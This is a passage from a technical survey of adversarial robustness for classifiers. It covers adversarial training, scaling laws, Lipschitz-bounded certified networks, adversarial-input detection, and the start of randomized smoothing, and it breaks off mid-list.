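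Adversarial training can fail completely when the inner search is weak. One-step attacks need much less computation, and training with them works at small budgets. But *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at a budget of 12/255 had a clean accuracy of 80.2% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack. Such a network resists FGSM, but its decision boundary has not moved away from the images. Several variants of one-step training avoid this collapse, and the best of them kept a robust accuracy of 32.1% at the same budget.

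Even an exact inner search would cover only the training images. The margin may not extend to new images, and for several years results on this were discouraging.

### What TRADES trades

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the ordinary error on clean inputs and the *boundary error*, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the figures on RobustBench give a clean error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%, for a total robust error of at least 56.0%.

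Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the form that later papers use, it is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L_w(x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p_w(x),\, p_w(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_w(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ. The first term asks for the correct answer on the clean image. The second ignores the correct answer and penalises any change in the network's output within the budget. The weight $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at a very large $\beta$ the best solution is to give every input the same answer, which is perfectly stable and useless.

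At intermediate values, a larger $\beta$ usually lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, raises robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% for $\beta = 3$ and then dropped to 70.7%, so raising $\beta$ beyond 3 lowered both. Earlier work had found 5 to be the best value for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that most of this research uses, so a designer has to tune $\beta$ for each architecture.

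### Robust overfitting, and why generated images reduce it

Running longer seldom does much harm in ordinary training, but it does in adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the typical curve for a small CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy on test images jumps at epoch 100, when the trainer first reduces the step size, and then declines for the rest of the run. Meanwhile the loss on the training images keeps falling, and clean accuracy on test images stays about the same, so tracking clean accuracy alone will not reveal the decline. In this pattern, called *robust overfitting*, further training widens the margin around the training images but narrows it around unseen images.

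A simple remedy is to hold back some images, attack them after every epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best. Another is to train on images from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into pictures. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) consider this the most effective remedy so far. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. The robust accuracies here are against PGD at 8/255.

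| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a long run passes over each of them hundreds of times, often enough for the network to memorise them. With 50 million generated images, the network trains on each one only once or a few times, so it can lower its loss only by learning patterns that hold for images in general.

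This works surprisingly well, given that the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs and so adds no new information about the world. Earlier papers mostly credited the quality of the generated images. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main factor, and note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also trained the classifier's internal representation to resemble the diffusion model's, which raised a transformer's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0% and its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%.

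### The 2024 scaling law

If more images help, one can ask how far more of everything would go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained over 200 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out. They varied the number of weights $N$ from 6 to 316 million, the number of training images $D$ from 5 to 100 million, and the quality of the generated images, then fitted the loss under attack with

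$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality.

According to the fit, the previous record holder had too many weights for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computation on more images, scored one point higher. For their largest run, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different generated images and over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The resulting network leads RobustBench with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the old record.

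Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, however, the law predicts a plateau near 90%, and getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe would change them. The safer conclusion is that this recipe would need an impractical amount of compute well before it solved the problem.

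Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether 100% robust accuracy is possible. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The three people later labelled the originals too, and were about 25% less accurate on the altered versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, and 727 images were invalid by this standard. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different object. If people labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

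The study used only three raters, all from the team itself, so its evidence is weak, and the match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. The attack also targeted the network, so the study doesn't measure how robust people are. But it suggests that the standard benchmark budget is already too large for around 7% of CIFAR-10 images, in the same sense that a budget of 0.4 was too large for handwritten digits. This matters less for the designer in the example, because the required radius there is far smaller than the benchmark budget.

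Progress since 2024 has been slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues reported a higher figure in 2025 for a network that is not on the leaderboard. Their largest vision transformer had a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76%, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 44.07%. On CIFAR-10, it improved on Bartoldson and colleagues' network by 1.3 points in robust accuracy and 2.1 points in clean accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy may matter more to users.

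### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 8 points. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and researchers have since argued about whether the same is true of real problems.

In some cases, a classifier can become robust only by losing clean accuracy. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. The second is +0.1 or −0.1 and always matches it. An attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. A classifier that uses only the second number has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%, because the attacker can always reverse the sign. One that uses only the first number scores 90% on both. No classifier can do better than 90% under attack, because the inputs (1, 0.1)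 and (1, −0.1) belong to different classes and are exactly 0.2 apart. An attacker can turn either into the other, so a robust classifier can at best get the more common one right and the rarer one wrong. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, a line cut into strips of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly has a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%.

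In both examples the attacker can reach an input that truly belongs to the other class. If all inputs of different classes were more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gave every point the label of the nearest input would make no errors, clean or attacked. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than 16/255 at some pixel, so for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 there is little reason to think that inputs of different classes being too close together explains a loss of 8 points.

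A shortage of data is the more likely cause of the tradeoff. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) addresses this shortage by using an ordinarily trained classifier to label a large stock of extra images and training the robust network on those as well, with a TRADES term for each. Wu and colleagues' results with generated images also support this explanation, since clean and robust accuracy each rose by about 17 points, which could not have happened if one could improve only at the other's expense.

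A gap remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The middle column of the table includes only networks with a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Mean loss of clean accuracy, same architecture | Mean loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
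| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |

These averages include many old networks, which makes the loss of clean accuracy look larger than it is for a new design. But many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra images, and most of the ordinary networks paired with them were not, which makes the loss look smaller. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the mean clean accuracy was 93.65%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. A designer today should therefore expect to lose several percentage points. It is not yet known whether enough data would eliminate the loss.

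### Choosing the training budget

The training budget should be at least the required radius, not just the foreseen perturbation. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained at 0.3, stayed accurate at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. Training far beyond the required radius lowers accuracy considerably. The best one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gave these results on CIFAR-10, with each network tested at its own training budget.

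| Training and test budget (max norm) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 71.1% | 32.1% |

The required radius already contains a safety factor, so a designer who doubles it again "to be safe" pays for the same caution twice.

In adversarial training, the choice of distance measure matters as much as the size of the perturbations. The standard benchmark closest to the example's required radius has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. On this benchmark, Huang and colleagues tested a large WideResNet trained on max-norm attacks, and it classified 69.8% of the images correctly under attack. Wu and colleagues list 85.0% for the same architecture trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. Their own transformer reaches 86.1%, with a clean accuracy of 97.0%.

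### Cost, and whether to start from a pretrained model

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out why a training step with TRADES and 10 steps of PGD takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The unit is one forward pass, which calculates the network's scores once. Working back from the loss to the weights takes about two units, so an ordinary step takes three. Each PGD step takes one forward pass and one unit to find the slope of the loss with respect to the image, so the ten steps take 20 units, and the clean image takes one more pass. The TRADES loss then takes two more forward passes and four units for the weights, which brings the total to 27.

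Adversarial training adds computation only during training, so the finished network answers as fast as any other of its size. A company that expects heavy use can shift more of the computation to training by choosing a smaller network. Under the scaling law, a network half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 10% more training computation, and it needs less computation for each answer.

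Starting from a large pretrained model can save effort when one exists for the same kind of image. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues took a vision transformer that had learned general features from a large image collection and fine-tuned it on images attacked at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 73.8% and its robust accuracy was 51.6%. Adding 4 million generated images raised robust accuracy to 54.9%. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning part of a pretrained diffusion model gave a robust accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 55.3% for a WideResNet trained from scratch, though clean accuracy was 3 points higher. Training from scratch on many generated images has a better record for the 32×32 images in the example.

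Pretraining does not replace adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by only 3.2% on average, and ten times as many weights reduced it by 13.4%.

### Text classifiers and vision-language models

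The computation needed for adversarial training may be less of an obstacle for language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to bring the success rate of a strong text attack on spam classifiers below 10%. The classifiers were built on Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The computation needed grew roughly as $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining computation grows faster than that, so the share needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The result depends on the attack used in training, since no model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack that tries random words. A 10% success rate is also a loose target when attackers can try repeatedly.

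There is much less evidence for vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. An attacker can perturb the picture to influence a long written answer, so there is no single decision boundary to move away from the input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested how the computation a model spends on each answer affects its robustness to strong attacks. Extra computation made the models considerably more robust, but only if their training had already prepared them to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. Better performance on clean inputs did not by itself improve performance on attacked ones. According to the paper, adversarial training can also harm a model's ordinary performance, a trade-off already known from small image classifiers.

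## Proving a margin with Lipschitz-bounded networks

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the inputs, but it gives no proof of how far. One way to get a proof is to limit how fast the classifier's scores can change. A score function $F$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if moving the input by any distance changes the scores by at most $L$ times that distance:

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } \delta.$$

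If the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is known and small, a tiny change to the input cannot make a large score margin fall to zero, and a single run of the network gives both its answer and a certified radius.

### The certificate

The certified $\ell_2$ radius is the score margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$:

$$C(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it. Let $y$ be the winning class and $j$ any other. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by a vector $\Delta$ of length at most $L\|\delta\|$. For a given length, $\Delta$ reduces the lead of $y$ over $j$ most when it lowers $y$'s score and raises $j$'s by $\|\Delta\|/\sqrt{2}$ each, leaving the other scores unchanged. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$, and it stays positive as long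 as $\|\delta\|$ is below $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$.

If $L = 1$ and the score margin is 0.5, the certified radius is $0.5/1.414 \approx 0.354$. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up by 0.25, so the two tie. The image is certified at the required radius of 72/255 (0.282) but would not be at 108/255 (0.424). With $L = 1$, the score margins needed for 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are almost exactly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

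Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the score margin and $L$ by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. $L$ must be a true upper bound, because a value that is too low makes the radius too large. Even with a correct $L$, rounding in the network's arithmetic can invalidate a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrates this with counterexamples.

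### Why the bound is useless for an ordinary network

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer $Wx + b$ is the *spectral norm* of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. The constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their individual constants, so an upper bound $L$ is easy to compute for most networks.

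The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. For example, one layer might stretch the first coordinate by 10 and shrink the second to a tenth, and the next layer might do the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two constants is 100. Ten such pairs would give a product of $10^{20}$. Real layers don't cancel so neatly, but the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next one stretches most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large networks.

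Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose their certificate was on a small network with ordinary training. The distance it certified was about 80 times smaller than the distance at which DeepFool found an error. They estimated that the layer-by-layer bound accounted for a factor of 39.9, while using one constant for the whole input space instead of a separate one around each image accounted for a factor of only 1.13.

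Even an exact Lipschitz constant would not give every network a large provable radius. The ResNet-56 whose score margin of 10.2 vanished within a distance of 0.07 must have an $L$ of at least $10.2/(0.07\sqrt{2}) \approx 103$. Scaling down its weights after training until $L$ is 1 would divide the score margin by the same factor and leave the provable radius unchanged, so training has to control the constant from the start.

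### Three ways to control the constant

The ideal linear layer has an *orthogonal* matrix, meaning $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Such a layer rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the product bound stays tight when these layers are stacked.

One approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use

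$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big\|W^\top W - I\big\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so training ends near an orthogonal matrix but usually not on one. Small excesses add up: if each of 30 layers has a constant of 1.05, the product is 4.3, and the certified radius is less than a quarter of what the designer intended.

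A *parameterization* removes the competition. Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, while the network uses $\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed formula whose result is 1-Lipschitz (has a constant of at most 1) for every $\theta$. The Cayley transform, for instance, sets $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ and computes

$$\Phi(\theta) = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix the result is a rotation. The formula makes each training step slower, but for most such layers one can compute $\Phi(\theta)$ once after training and store it.

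The remaining approach keeps $W$ itself orthogonal and changes the update rule. Suppose a 2×2 layer starts as the identity and a gradient step would turn it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix lengthens every vector by 0.5%, so it is no longer orthogonal. The modified update turns the same step into a rotation by 0.1 radians, which preserves lengths. For larger matrices, it removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths, then multiplies $W$ by the matrix exponential of the rest, which is always orthogonal. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found an update of this kind that works directly on the small kernels of a convolutional layer.

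### One 1-Lipschitz layer in detail

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, give a parameterization that needs no matrix inversion. Take any matrix $P$, compute $P^\top P$, and multiply column $i$ of $P$ by

$$D_{ii} = \Big(\textstyle\sum_j \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The layer uses $W = PD$. For example,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^\top P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

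The rows of $P^\top P$ add up to 4 and 16, so the two factors are 1/2 and 1/4, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original $P$ stretches some vectors by a factor of 3.7. $W$ lengthens no vector. For example, it turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), which has the same length.

To see that this works for every $P$, take an input $v$ and write $w = Dv$. Since $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ for any two numbers,

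$$\|Pw\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} (P^\top P)_{ij}\, w_i w_j \;\le\; \sum_{i,j} \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\, \frac{w_i^2 + w_j^2}{2} \;=\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_j \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\Big) w_i^2.$$

The bracketed expression on the right is $1/D_{ii}^2$, and $w_i = D_{ii}v_i$, so the last sum equals $\sum_i v_i^2 = \|v\|^2$, which means the output is never longer than the input.

In the example, $W$ shrinks the vector (2, −1) to a quarter of its length. After a few such layers, two images that differ in that direction would get almost the same scores. If the columns of $P$ were at right angles, $P^\top P$ would have zeros off its diagonal and $W$ would preserve every length. The formula doesn't require this, but training moves towards nearly orthogonal matrices anyway, because a layer that shrinks its input leaves less room for large score margins.

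Activation functions can also shrink the distances between inputs. ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, and many 1-Lipschitz networks replace it with a function that groups the numbers into pairs and sorts within each pair, which preserves the Euclidean norm of the whole list.

### Losses that push for a larger score margin

A network with $L = 1$ can still have a score margin close to zero on every image, in which case its certified radii are correct but too small to be useful. The loss therefore has to reward a wide score margin as well as a correct answer. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ to the score of every class except the true one, so the true class scores highest only if the certified radius exceeds $\varepsilon$.

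Prach and Lampert subtract an offset $o$ from the true class's score, which has the same effect, and divide all the scores by a *temperature* $t$. With two classes, the network's probability for the true class during training becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m - o)/t}},$$

and the loss pushes the score margin $m$ upwards with a force of $1 - p$. Take the image with $m = 0.5$ and set $t = 1/4$. Without an offset, $p$ is 88% and the force is 0.12, so training has nearly finished with this image. With $o = 0.4$, the offset for 72/255, $p$ drops to 60% and the force more than triples. A higher temperature pushes harder still on images that are already right, which improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

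Other losses differ in which classes or images they emphasise. GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified" and gives it the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. An image has a certificate at $\varepsilon$ exactly when this class does not win. EMMA adjusts the added amount according to whichever wrong class is currently closest. The loss used for the BRONet network gives less weight to images that are already well past the target, so that training concentrates on the others. Setting the target too high in any of these losses favours a network that gives every image the same answer, as a very large $\beta$ does in TRADES.

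### LipNeXt and the price of a safety factor

In January 2026, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to 2 billion weights. Its update rule keeps square matrices orthogonal, and it uses no convolutions. Each block multiplies the values at every position by an orthogonal matrix, moves some of the results one position up, down, left or right, and applies the inverse of that matrix. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers.

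The shifts follow from a theorem in the same paper. If a single-channel convolution wraps around at the image's edges and preserves all lengths, its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Without shifts, the blocks cannot combine information from different positions. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

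To save time, training approximates the matrix exponential by the first few terms of its series, which is accurate because each update is small. The remaining errors accumulate, so after each pass over the data, training replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results as Hu and colleagues report them. "AOL" is Prach and Lampert's layer, and "generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

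| Network | Weights | Training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | original | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | original | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | with generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | with generated | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
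| LipNeXt | 512 million | with generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For a designer who expects perturbations of up to 36/255, the bottom row shows the share of test images protected at each safety factor. A factor of 1 protects 81.7% of them. A factor of 2 lowers that share by 13.1 percentage points, and a factor of 3 lowers it by 25.9. The decline is nearly even, at 11 to 13 points for each additional 36/255. At the required radius of 72/255, 68.6% of the images are classified correctly and certified, which meets a requirement to protect 60%. If accuracy falls linearly between the last two columns, the largest factor that still meets this requirement is about 2.7.

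The ranking of networks depends on the radius. Among those trained on the original images, AOL has by far the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. The largest LipNeXt improves on BRONet by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but by only 1.2 points in certified accuracy at 72/255, so a designer who cares mainly about that radius gains little from using seven times as many weights.

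Certified accuracy is also well below accuracy measured under attack. Wu and colleagues' transformer classified 86.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a budget of 0.42. Some of the 30-point difference comes from requiring a proof, and some may come from adversarial inputs to the transformer that no attack has found.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii. At $\varepsilon = 1$, their 2-billion-weight model has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier 1-Lipschitz network. At $\varepsilon = 36/255$, their clean accuracy is 57.0% and their certified accuracy is 41.2%. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon = 1$, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness step.

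On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 22.9% to 30.0%, but adding depth stopped helping at around 64 layers. The 1-billion-weight model trained slightly faster per pass over ImageNet than the 86-million-weight BRONet, partly because it can use low-precision arithmetic.

### How much more data helps

On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data seems to limit certified accuracy more than network size does. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of different sizes, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Training longer on the same images helped much less.

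At that rate, recovering the 13.1 points lost with a safety factor of 2 would take about six times as much data. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate was measured at a different radius and on different networks. The rate also can't hold forever. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, the curve flattens.

The networks had enough capacity. One reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on test images. A single architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function used to train it.

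Prach and Lampert use a constructed problem to explain why robust learning needs more data. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One more coordinate equals the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary learner only has to use the sign of that last coordinate. Because an attacker can erase it, a robust learner needs the label for nearly every combination of the other coordinates, and 30 coordinates have about a billion combinations.

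CIFAR-10 has something of the same structure. The researchers split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The last 2,560 directions contain about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on only those reached about 85% test accuracy. One trained on only the first 16, which contain about 72% of the variation, reached 43%. When the researchers kept both groups and removed the directions in between, ordinary training still reached 86%, while certified training reached 35%. Much of the information that makes photographs easy to classify is therefore too faint for a robust classifier to rely on.

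Generated images reduce the shortage of training data, as they do in adversarial training. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255.

### Why attention layers have no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers, do not fit this scheme. Their *attention* layers replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights come from products of the items themselves:

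$$\mathrm{Att}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x\,W_Q W_K^\top x^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) x\,W_V,$$

where the rows of $x$ are the items, each a list of $d$ numbers, the $W$ matrices are learned, and softmax turns each row of products into positive weights that add up to 1.

If three items are the single numbers $s$, $t$ and $-t$, and all the learned matrices are 1, the first item's attention weights are proportional to $e^{s^2}$, $e^{st}$ and $e^{-st}$. At $s = 0$ the weights are equal, so the average is 0. When $t = 10$, increasing $s$ from 0 to 0.01 shifts the weights slightly towards $+10$ and raises the average to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in $s$. When $t = 100$, the same increase raises the average to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change in $s$. Close to $s = 0$ the amplification is $(1 + 2t^2)/3$, which grows without limit as the items move apart, so no single Lipschitz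 constant $L$ covers all inputs.

If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but it can be too large to be useful. Researchers have also changed the attention mechanism. One version replaces the dot products with negative squared distances, which gives a finite constant that grows with sequence length. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation, which can amplify small changes without limit as an item's numbers become nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

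Proving a margin this way for images therefore requires giving up standard attention, which LipNeXt replaces with shifts. Lipschitz certificates also exist for text, with a radius measured in edits, but they can't be applied to an ordinary language model because its layers have no Lipschitz constant.

### Detecting adversarial inputs to an existing classifier

Many organisations already have a classifier and cannot replace it. For them, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, proposed in October 2026 to leave the classifier alone and refuse suspicious inputs. An attacker who starts from a clean image $x$ has to use part of the budget to reach the decision boundary, and has only the rest to get away from it on the other side. If $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, the lead of one class over the other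 has changed by at least $m(x) + m(\hat{x})$, so

$$m(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| - m(x).$$

The defender doesn't know $m(x)$, but $m(x)$ is never negative, so refusing every input whose score margin is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ catches every successful attack within the budget.

When $L$ is known, Zhang and colleagues' rule amounts to refusing every input whose certified radius is at most $\varepsilon$. Yet they report that at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ their rule refused 31.5% of clean images on the 1-Lipschitz network SortNet, while a detector based on SortNet's own certified radius refused 59.0%. The two rules would agree if they used the same formula for the radius, so the difference probably comes from how each detector calculated it.

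An ordinary classifier has no useful $L$, so the detector estimates a local one. It runs its own ten-step attack on the incoming input $z$, ends at some $z'$ within distance $\varepsilon$, and computes

$$L' = \frac{m(z) - m(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon},$$

where both score margins refer to the answer at $z$, so $m(z')$ is negative if the attack changed that answer. The detector refuses $z$ if $m(z) + m(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon$. Putting the estimate into this test leaves only $m(z') \le 0$. In other words, the basic detector refuses exactly those inputs whose answer its own attack can change. That is a sensible rule, since an adversarial input always has a point with a different answer within $\varepsilon$, namely the original image. But it works only if the ten steps find such a point.

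A second version also moves from $z$ to a nearby local maximum of the score margin and uses the distance to that maximum in its test. Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which each version provably detects an attack. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the basic version's condition held for 83.4% of successful attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Checking the condition requires the original image, so a defender using the method cannot tell which inputs the guarantee covers.

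On the same network and at the same budget, the basic detector caught every attack in the test but refused 74.8% of clean images. By comparison, refusing every image that the largest LipNeXt cannot certify at 72/255 (0.282) would turn away at most 31.4% of clean images. Adversarial training of the existing classifier lowered the detector's refusals to 18.0%, and the detector still caught 97.0% of attacks. Because the estimate is local, the method also runs on transformers. For one pretrained on ImageNet, the second version caught 99.3% of attacks at $\varepsilon = 1$ and refused 26.6% of clean images.

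Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that maximises the wrong answer's score margin. On ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it changed the answer on 33.6% of images, but only 2.8% also got past the basic detector. A stronger attacker would instead target the detector's search by looking for wrong answers from which ten gradient steps make no progress. Gradient masking, which has misled many testers, would then help the attacker.

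## Proving a margin by averaging over random noise

A Lipschitz-bounded network needs a special architecture, which rules out most classifiers that organisations already have. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and counts the answers. It produces certificates for a system built this way around any classifier, even one that can only be queried. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that such a count can support, after two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. Each certificate requires thousands of runs of the classifier and has a small chance of being wrong.

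### Noise, votes and a radius

Call the original classifier $f$ the *base classifier*. The *smoothed classifier* $g$ returns the class that $f$ returns most often when the input carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every number:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling.

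1. Run $f$ on a few noisy copies of the input, say 100, and note the most common class, A.
2. Run $f$ on many fresh noisy copies, say 100,000, and count how many get the answer A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit $p$ on A's true share of the votes. The limit may be too high with a probability of at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return A with the certified $\ell_2$ radius
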